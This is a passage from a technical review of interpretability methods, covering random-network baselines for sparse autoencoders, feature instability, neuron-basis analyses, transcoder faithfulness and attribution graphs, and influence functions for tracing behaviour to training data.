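All of these scores measure how well a description predicts when a unit is active. This is only an association between text and the unit's activity, so a description could score perfectly even if the unit had no effect on what the model writes.

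### Why a null case matters

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis common at the time found 16 small volumes of tissue that appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested 8,064 volumes, and about one in a thousand would pass their threshold by chance, so some false positives were almost certain. When they corrected for the number of tests, no responses remained.

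The dead salmon was a null case, meaning that what the researchers were looking for was known to be absent. If an analysis finds it there, the same finding from that analysis in a living brain is poor evidence. An SAE offers even more chances for coincidence than a brain scan, because it has tens of thousands of units and a language model can suggest a theme for each.

An untrained network is the closest equivalent of a dead salmon. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too.

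In a control that gave each token fresh random numbers every time it occurred, the scores fell close to chance. This helps explain the main result. Even in a network with random weights, the word "serendipitous" produces the same input numbers each time, so an SAE can find a unit that responds to that word, and a language model will label it correctly. The high score is accurate, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

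Training did make a difference in the smallest models, where the random versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct tokens each unit responded to. In trained models this number rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract concepts, while in random models it stayed at one or a few. SAEs on trained models do seem to pick up something that training put there, but the usual scores mostly don't reflect it.

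### Tests with a known answer

With a real model, nobody knows the true list of features, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose themselves. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 of these features. They gave four SAE designs the right total number of units and the right number of active units, and counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction closely matched it.

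In the simpler version, where every feature was equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) each explained about 67% of the variance. A perfect reconstruction would explain 100%, and always guessing the average would explain 0%. Yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The frequencies the researchers chose help explain how so few features can account for so much of the variance, since the most common 8% make up a little over half of all feature activity. Explained variance was also too similar across the designs to show that TopK had recovered about five times as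 many features as the others.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that real models would be even harder for SAEs, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. This isn't certain, because their artificial activations were also more crowded, and a less crowded layer might be easier to separate. The artificial activations had 20 active features for 100 numbers, whereas their SAEs on Gemma had at most 320 active units for 2,304 numbers. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while learning bad features, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

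Their second experiment compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random while the decoder learned. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

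The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones throughout. For one design, their explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary SAEs. For another, their label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. The fully frozen SAEs scored lower on reconstruction, at about 0.6. But in a test of whether a single unit can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary one.

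The most important comparison for causal claims uses RAVEL, a test that edits a fact inside the model. For example, researchers copy some units' values from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris, aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French. The score counts both whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72–0.74, SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.57–0.62, and soft-frozen SAEs reached 0.78.

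This test is an intervention, and random parts largely passed it, probably because the researchers train a mask to choose which units to copy, based on which choices produce the right edit. With 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, some combination will come close to almost any desired change. A successful edit therefore shows only that the SAE's directions can express the change, not that each direction is a part the model uses.

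The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence against SAEs than "random baselines match trained SAEs" suggests, because training could still improve the soft-frozen directions substantially. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still reach about 0.6 with a real feature. The fully frozen versions are the stricter baseline, and ordinary SAEs clearly beat them on reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

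### Features that change with the SAE

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found a model's real parts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had about 131,000 units and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both.

The units an SAE finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved units from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while others were finer versions of units it already had. They also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE and found that many units broke down further. A unit for Einstein, for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".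 They concluded that researchers should either look for basic units in another way or choose the size of SAE that suits the task.

A third kind of instability follows from the loss. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, A and B, which always appear together at strength 1. An SAE with one unit for each has a penalty of (1 + 1)λ = 2λ. An SAE with a single unit pointing along A + B rebuilds the activation just as well with a value of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The merged unit has the lower loss even though the model represents A and B separately.

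The same thing happens if B never appears without A. The lowest penalty then comes from one unit for A alone and another for A and B together. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real SAEs and named it feature absorption. A unit that appears to mean "starts with S" may fail to activate on certain words beginning with S, because the units for those words represent that information instead. They also showed that an SAE with fewer units than the model has features tends to blend correlated features together.

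Merging two concepts into one unit is a worse problem for causal questions than ordinary noise. If harm and refusal nearly always occur together in the SAE's training data, one unit may cover both, even if the model represents them in separate directions. Switching that unit off would stop refusals, but the researcher could not tell whether the model had lost its representation of harm or of refusal. More data of the same kind would not help, because harm and refusal would still be correlated.

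### What SAEs are still good for

Heap and colleagues raise the best reply to their own experiment. A random network differs from a dead salmon in that real text passes through it. Language is already sparse, in that most concepts are absent from most sentences, and a random network may largely preserve that structure or even add to it. If so, an SAE that finds this structure is describing the network correctly. This reply defends the SAE, but it also means that label scores can't serve as evidence of learned computation, which is how researchers had often used them.

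Some SAE features do change a model's behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers raised the value of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A label score could not have shown this effect. But directions found without an SAE can also steer a model, as Arditi and colleagues showed with a refusal direction they found by subtracting one average activation from another. Some SAE features also fail to steer the model. In a preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner say that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer. If that holds up, researchers can identify influential features partly by looking at how the rest of the model uses them, which the SAE's loss does not take into account.

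A more modest defence of SAEs is that they suggest hypotheses. A researcher who doesn't yet have one can look for possible causes among the features that are active when a model misbehaves. Instability matters less here, because the researcher will test the hypothesis in another way. The drawback is the time spent on false leads. Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged in 2025 that SAEs were not producing good enough results and made them a lower priority.

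### Going back to neurons

Cammarata, who helped popularise the cat-and-car neuron, now argues that researchers misread the original evidence and that no second network is needed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also revisited the circuit that first led him and Chris Olah to propose superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and later neurons were expected to recover it from that combination. He now says that nothing in the network does so.

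He blames InceptionV1's unreadable last layer on its architecture. When he trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars, where a larger version had several for different kinds.

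For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. He counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be chains of association. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts and what he regards as a single job.

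Other groups had also been turning to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and used them to trace circuits. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

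Their sparsity result may not describe language models in general. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. On this measure, the larger model is proportionally sparser, but explaining a single prediction requires accounting for about twenty times as many neurons.

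*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, goes further towards the causal question by examining what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The neuron's automatic label, which describes when it is active, does not mention John.

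Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. Their finding is narrower than the claim that neurons respond to only one thing, but arguably more useful because it concerns a neuron's effect on the rest of the model.

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay promises too much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly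 changed the overall picture.

Potts's first complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in October, because the two November studies supplied experiments that the essay lacked. Hilton's complaint is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because we could know the main job of most neurons without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

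A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that matter most for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability research began partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations.

### Would readable neurons settle the causal question?

Neurons avoid several problems with SAEs. They are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error and no dependence on the random starting values of a second network. Two researchers who study the same model have the same list of neurons, and each neuron's output direction is fixed in the weights. The list also includes rarely active neurons that an SAE might have skipped because they contribute little to the average error.

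A neuron's label can still be wrong in the same ways as an SAE unit's. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report measures association, and telling relevant passages from random text is a fairly easy test. In another test, which comes closer to measuring causal effect, they removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activity simulated from the written description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A description that captures only a correlate of the neuron's activity, and misses the part that affects later layers, should do badly on this test.

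Even a correct description of every neuron would not show whether the model refused because it recognised harm, since that recognition may involve many neurons together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Switching off one neuron may therefore have no visible effect even if that neuron contributes to the answer.

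Readable neurons are probably best seen as stronger candidates for causal experiments. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so their advantage was not in prediction.

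In the filing-cabinet example, a researcher might find one group of neurons that responds to burglary and another that responds to the phrase "filing cabinet", both active when the model refuses. The labels would make the two explanations to compare obvious. To choose between them, the researcher would still have to switch off each group in turn and see whether the model kept refusing.

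## Does a trained copy of a layer work the way the layer does?

A readable neuron or SAE feature describes part of what a layer's activations contain. To explain a refusal, researchers also need to know how features in one layer produce features in the next, for example how "burglary" and "asks for instructions" combine into a decision to refuse. This is hard to trace with SAEs because a real layer lies between one SAE's features and the next. Each feature feeds into many neurons in that layer, and their non-linear responses depend on what else is active.

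### Replacing a layer

The difficulty is in the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the layers that work on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to stand in for them. A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y:

ŷ = Wᵈᵉᶜ f(Wᵉⁿᶜx + bᵉⁿᶜ) + bᵈᵉᶜ

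Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty like an SAE's. Each unit reads one direction from the input and writes one direction to the output, so a researcher can follow a path through the transcoder and ignore the MLP's neurons.

The new training target turns a description of activations into an imitation of a calculation, a change that Olah (2025) writes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he underappreciated at the time. An SAE is a valid account of what an activation contains if its features are readable and add up to the right activation. A transcoder can meet the same standard and still be misleading, because different calculations can produce the same output, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Olah calls a copy mechanistically faithful if it also uses the same mechanism as the original.

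### Drawing an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to map how Anthropic's models reach particular answers. Each feature in these transcoders reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

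An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others. To draw it, the researchers fix the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on other tokens, at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. If an earlier feature has the value 2 and the weight from it to a later feature is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. If the other contributions are 0.5 and −0.2, the later feature's total input is 0.9.

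Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning the weakest features typically removes about nine in ten features and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the simplified graph has three main paths. Each starts at one of the last three words and runs through features that promote that word's first letter in the right position.

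### What the copy gets wrong

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the research model with all its MLPs replaced by the transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, which excluded easier tokens that would have raised the figure. Errors also build up in this test, because each replaced layer passes slightly wrong activations to the next.

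The graphs come from a corrected version that matches the original exactly. If an MLP outputs 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the researchers add the missing 0.8 as a constant called an error node. This correction guarantees the match, so the match is no evidence that the copy is good. An error node influences other nodes but has no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

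These gaps can hide what a safety researcher wants to see. When someone garbled the spelling of a request for password-stealing software, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to the request. The graphs also leave out how attention layers select which tokens to take information from. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed information arriving from option B but not how the model had identified B as correct.

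Agreement can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on prompts from the tasks under study. The paper concludes from this that a poor copy was not the reason it failed to find a certain kind of circuit. That inference is too strong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs is a behavioural test, so two mechanisms that always give the same output will pass it equally well.

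### Checking the graph against the original

A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing a feature's contribution to the original model's MLP outputs and then running the later layers. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the final digits and another handles the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph, and the 8 is what the model would get by adding 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would give 92.

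The researchers also removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect on later features was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Some of this agreement is expected, because with attention fixed, a direct connection in the graph is a linear effect that the intervention nearly has to reproduce. The informative cases are therefore those where one feature affects another through a third.

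A more demanding test is to make the same change in the copy and the original, then compare all the effects that follow. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means about 36% of the squared size of one response lies outside the direction of the other. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than a long chain from prompt to answer.

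The tests in the case studies mostly confirmed the graphs, but they were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether effects went in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the answer. Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability research, reports that several groups have since built their own versions and reproduced many of the findings. The findings are therefore less likely to result from a coding error or a peculiarity of Anthropic's models, but the other groups also rely on transcoders, so any faults in that method could affect their results too.

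### A perfect fit with the wrong mechanism

Olah's toy model shows how a copy can fit its training data while using a mechanism the original lacks. The original is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each output depends only on the input in the same position. The training inputs are sparse, with most values at zero and the rest drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them learns almost exactly the right solution, with one unit for the positive half of each input's range and another for the negative half.

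Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the transcoder's training data. The correct solution needs three active units on p, one for each 1. A single unit can do the same job by recognising p as a whole and writing out the answer:

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

If p makes up 5% of the data, using one unit for it instead of three saves an average of 0.1 active units per input, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found such a unit when p made up 5% of the data, and the three ordinary units had rotated so that they were no longer active on p. How strongly the transcoder memorised p depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

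To see where the copy and the layer part ways, take λ = 1 and b = 2. The memorising unit then has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on p and which it adds to all three outputs. Suppose the ordinary unit for x₁ has become ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with matching versions for x₂ and x₃. For inputs that are zero or positive, the first three outputs are:

| First three inputs | Layer | Copy |
|---|---|---|
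| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.8) | (1, 1, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The copy matches the layer exactly on the repeated input and on inputs with a single positive value, which are common in sparse data. Lowering the third input to 0.8 should change only the third output, but in the copy it changes all three. At (1, 1, 0), no unit is active. Few training inputs resemble those in the last two rows, so these errors add little to the average loss.

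An attribution graph for p would show the first output depending on all three inputs. Adding an error node would not correct this, because the copy makes no error on p. An intervention would expose the problem, since changing x₃ in the real layer does not change the first output.

A transcoder unit that memorises an input is correct if the original layer has memorised it too, as language models do with some texts. But a transcoder can also memorise an input that the original layer handles by a general rule, and its output on that input is the same whether it memorises the input or applies the rule.

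### Matching the slopes

Olah's proposed remedy uses the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On p, the first three rows and columns are:

| | Layer: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Copy: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs are identical on p, but six of these nine slopes differ by 1. Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences, here 6, to the training loss. Computing the whole table for a real layer would take a lot of computation, so Olah compares how the layer's and the copy's outputs change after a small change to the input in a random direction. Averaged over many directions, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor.

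In the toy model, the extra term removed the memorising unit, although the units for the three repeated inputs stayed slightly rotated. A single active unit makes the outputs rise and fall together in fixed proportions, whereas the layer's three outputs move independently on p. Reproducing that takes at least three active units, so memorising no longer lets the copy use fewer.

A transcoder might satisfy the new Jacobian penalty in an unintended way. A unit with large weights and a very negative bias can have a steep slope while barely being active, so it can satisfy the Jacobian term while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah saw this behaviour and found that a sparsity penalty closer to a count of active units helped.

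He expects superposition to prevent an exact match in real models. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one strong pattern for that feature and nine weak ones from the other features those neurons help to represent. The weak patterns are a side effect of sharing neurons, and a good copy should leave them out. A low Jacobian score is therefore hard to interpret, since nobody knows what score a faithful copy of a real layer would get.

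Olah also gives a reason to think that the divergence is limited. Each transcoder has to reproduce the real activations after a single non-linear step, so a copy that matches a model layer by layer has much less freedom than one that matches only its final answer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that must agree on the contents of memory after every operation are probably the same algorithm. This constraint limits how far the copy's mechanism can diverge across layers, but it didn't prevent divergence in the toy model, which has only one layer.

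### Measurements in language models

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians in the 18-layer research model. In this preliminary work, larger transcoders seemed less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues had found that larger transcoders reconstruct the same model's activations better, so a researcher who chose a transcoder by reconstruction error might choose a less faithful one.

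Part of the cause is the same limit that made the memorising unit fail. The outputs of a transcoder with 88 active features can vary in at most 88 independent ways, and those of a real MLP may vary in many more. Lindsey and colleagues tried units that each switch on a whole linear transformation instead of writing a single direction. With the same number of active units, these matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better, but the transformations were harder to interpret.

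*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's was about 0.3. Given Olah's warning, we can conclude little from that figure alone. But a much simpler copy, which keeps only the layer's most active neurons and needs no training, did as well or better in the later layers.

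Nearly all of the transcoder's similarity to the layer came from features that copied single neurons, reading and writing almost the same directions as those neurons. These features alone scored about 0.3, and all the others together scored about 0.05. The neuron copies were also more likely to reappear after retraining the transcoder from a different random start. Only about 22,000 of a million features recurred, close to the layer's count of 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately.

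In a test on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron copies cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The less closely aligned features that wrote to the same part of the activation had no comparable effect. So transcoders can find real causes, though here examining the model's own neurons would have revealed them too.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also challenge a finding by Ameisen and colleagues that transcoders imitate a model much better than its strongest neurons do. They reproduced the result, then trained one linear correction to the output of the selected neurons. The corrected neurons predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the activations less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not matter to the model's behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair to transcoders,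 because they are normally trained only to match activations, while the correction was trained partly to match the next-token probabilities.

Some of the remaining features may not be artefacts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while single neurons almost never were. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents the phrases this way. Their Jacobian test covers only very small changes to the input, so it does not show how the features would fare under the larger changes researchers use to check a graph.

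*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives better support for transcoders, because the true directions that each MLP wrote were known in advance. The transcoder's directions had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE's. Training a transcoder to imitate the layer's calculation seems to rule out many of the convenient but wrong features an SAE can learn. Olah's example contradicts the paper's stronger claim that a transcoder cannot learn such features.

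### Shortcuts across layers

Olah's argument about matching one step at a time is weaker for the cross-layer transcoders used to build Anthropic's graphs. These still have to reproduce every MLP's output, but they can predict a late layer's output directly from an early feature and skip the steps between.

The training penalty encourages this, much as an SAE's penalty encourages merging features that always appear together. The penalty depends on the combined length of all the directions a feature writes, so it is lower for one early feature that writes to two layers than for a separate feature for each. This is true even if the real model computes the second direction from the first.

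*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a transcoder can reproduce a network's answers without reproducing its steps. The paper uses a small network that evaluates a logical formula in a known series of steps, which the transcoder can replace with several one-step paths. Someone reading the transcoder's graph would wrongly conclude that the network looked up the answer instead of computing it step by step.

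Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in a real model of a trained copy working differently from the layers it replaces. For an analogy that asks for Copenhagen's country, a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed that chain into features at layer 1. The simpler graph is easier to read, with an average path length of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But it leaves out a sequence in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, and if the model works that way, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

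### Splitting up the weights instead

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces instead of training a separate copy. They choose pieces that add up to the original matrices, and look for the few that the model needs on each input.

A copy could use few pieces on each input and give the right output without working the way the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case, a lookup table with one made-up piece for each training example that produces the model's answer to that example. They therefore also require that the output stay the same when any combination of the pieces an input supposedly does not need is left in or taken out. In Olah's example, a memorising piece would produce (1, 1, 1) on the repeated input, and leaving in the three ordinary pieces would raise the output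 to (2, 2, 2). Training searches for the combinations that change the output most and penalises those changes.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When they allowed eight times as many weight pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in line with their size. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times larger, which suggests that the larger one had split them up. The figure for weight pieces was 2.7%.

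The pieces do not fully pass the method's own test. A 20-step search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces changed the model's predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities. A 320-step search changed them by 40, so some combinations still badly disrupt the output. The pieces also varied more between training runs than the features of normally trained transcoders did. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case two runs could produce different pieces without either being wrong.

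## Can a model's behaviour be traced to its training data?

Probes, SAEs and transcoders depend on the text researchers run through a model, and the model depends on the text developers trained it on. If two concepts always occur together in that text, more of it won't show which one matters. Some researchers therefore ask instead whether a model would still have a behaviour if certain training examples had been missing.

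### Two concepts that always occur together

Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic as their example. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 reviews, and every film review happens to be positive and every restaurant review negative:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Film review | 500 | 0 |
| Restaurant review | 0 | 500 |

The researcher finds a feature whose value is 1 on all the film reviews and −1 on all the restaurant reviews. Let s be 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and let t be 1 for films and −1 for restaurants. In this data s always equals t, so the formula

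feature = a·s + (1 − a)·t

fits perfectly for any value of a. The feature could track only sentiment (a = 1), only topic (a = 0) or an equal mixture (a = 0.5). Another 10,000 reviews of the same two kinds would not help.

If a dataset contains only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, a researcher can use negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews to test whether a feature represents sentiment, topic or a mixture. On a negative film review, a sentiment feature has the value −1, a topic feature 1 and an equal mixture 0. The researcher also needs positive restaurant reviews because the feature may not be a weighted sum of sentiment and topic. For example, a feature that responds only to positive film reviews would be −1 on both kinds of added review. It would match a sentiment feature on negative film reviews but not on positive restaurant reviews, where a sentiment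 feature is 1.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the variation researchers observe limits what they can identify. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even a method mathematically guaranteed to recover concepts from varied data will return a blend of the two, much as an SAE may merge them into one unit.

If developers had trained a model on these 1,000 reviews, it could have learned to use sentiment, topic or both, since each predicts the other perfectly. A researcher could not tell which from the training data, but could find out by testing the trained model on a negative film review. The image classifiers that identified fish by anglers' fingers had the same kind of gap in their training data, which included too few photographs of fish that nobody was holding.

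### Estimating the effect of one example

Training-data attribution tries to identify the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model once per example would take far too long, so they used influence functions, a method from statistics that estimates the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight in training. They then extended that estimate to removing the example.

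For a training example z and a test example z′, the estimated change in the test loss after removing z is

(1/n) · ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change with each of the model's parameters (its weights and biases), and so describes how z affects them during training. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the average training loss. Where the curvature is high, changing the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data, so removing z moves them less. The gradient ∇L(z′) converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the test loss. The factor is 1/n because z is one of n training examples. A positive result means that z helped the model on the test example.

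The simplest case is a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts θ for every input. Suppose its loss is half the squared error and its training values are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Training sets θ to their average, 3. We can estimate how removing the 6 would change the loss on a test example whose correct value is 0. The gradient of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3 on the removed example and 3 − 0 = 3 on the test example, and the curvature is 1. With four training examples, the estimated change in test loss is 3 × 1 × (−3) / 4 = −2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 would give θ = 2 and reduce the test loss from 4.5 to 2, a change of −2.5. The estimate would be closer with more training examples.

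Koh and Liang also compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, using a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The two closely matched for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence.

### What the estimate means in a large network

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is usually true of a neural network. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced most of the resulting mismatch between the formula's estimates and actual retraining to three causes. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution from the one near the finished model. Researchers also add a constant to the curvature to make H invertible, which penalises large changes to the parameters. And developers often stop training early, so the parameters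 would have kept changing even with the same data.

They found that influence functions come much closer to answering another question. Starting from the finished parameters θˢ, it asks which parameters θ minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on its training data, with D measuring the size of the change. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The solution, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, describes roughly how the finished model would change if it had to do worse on z while otherwise staying as similar as possible.

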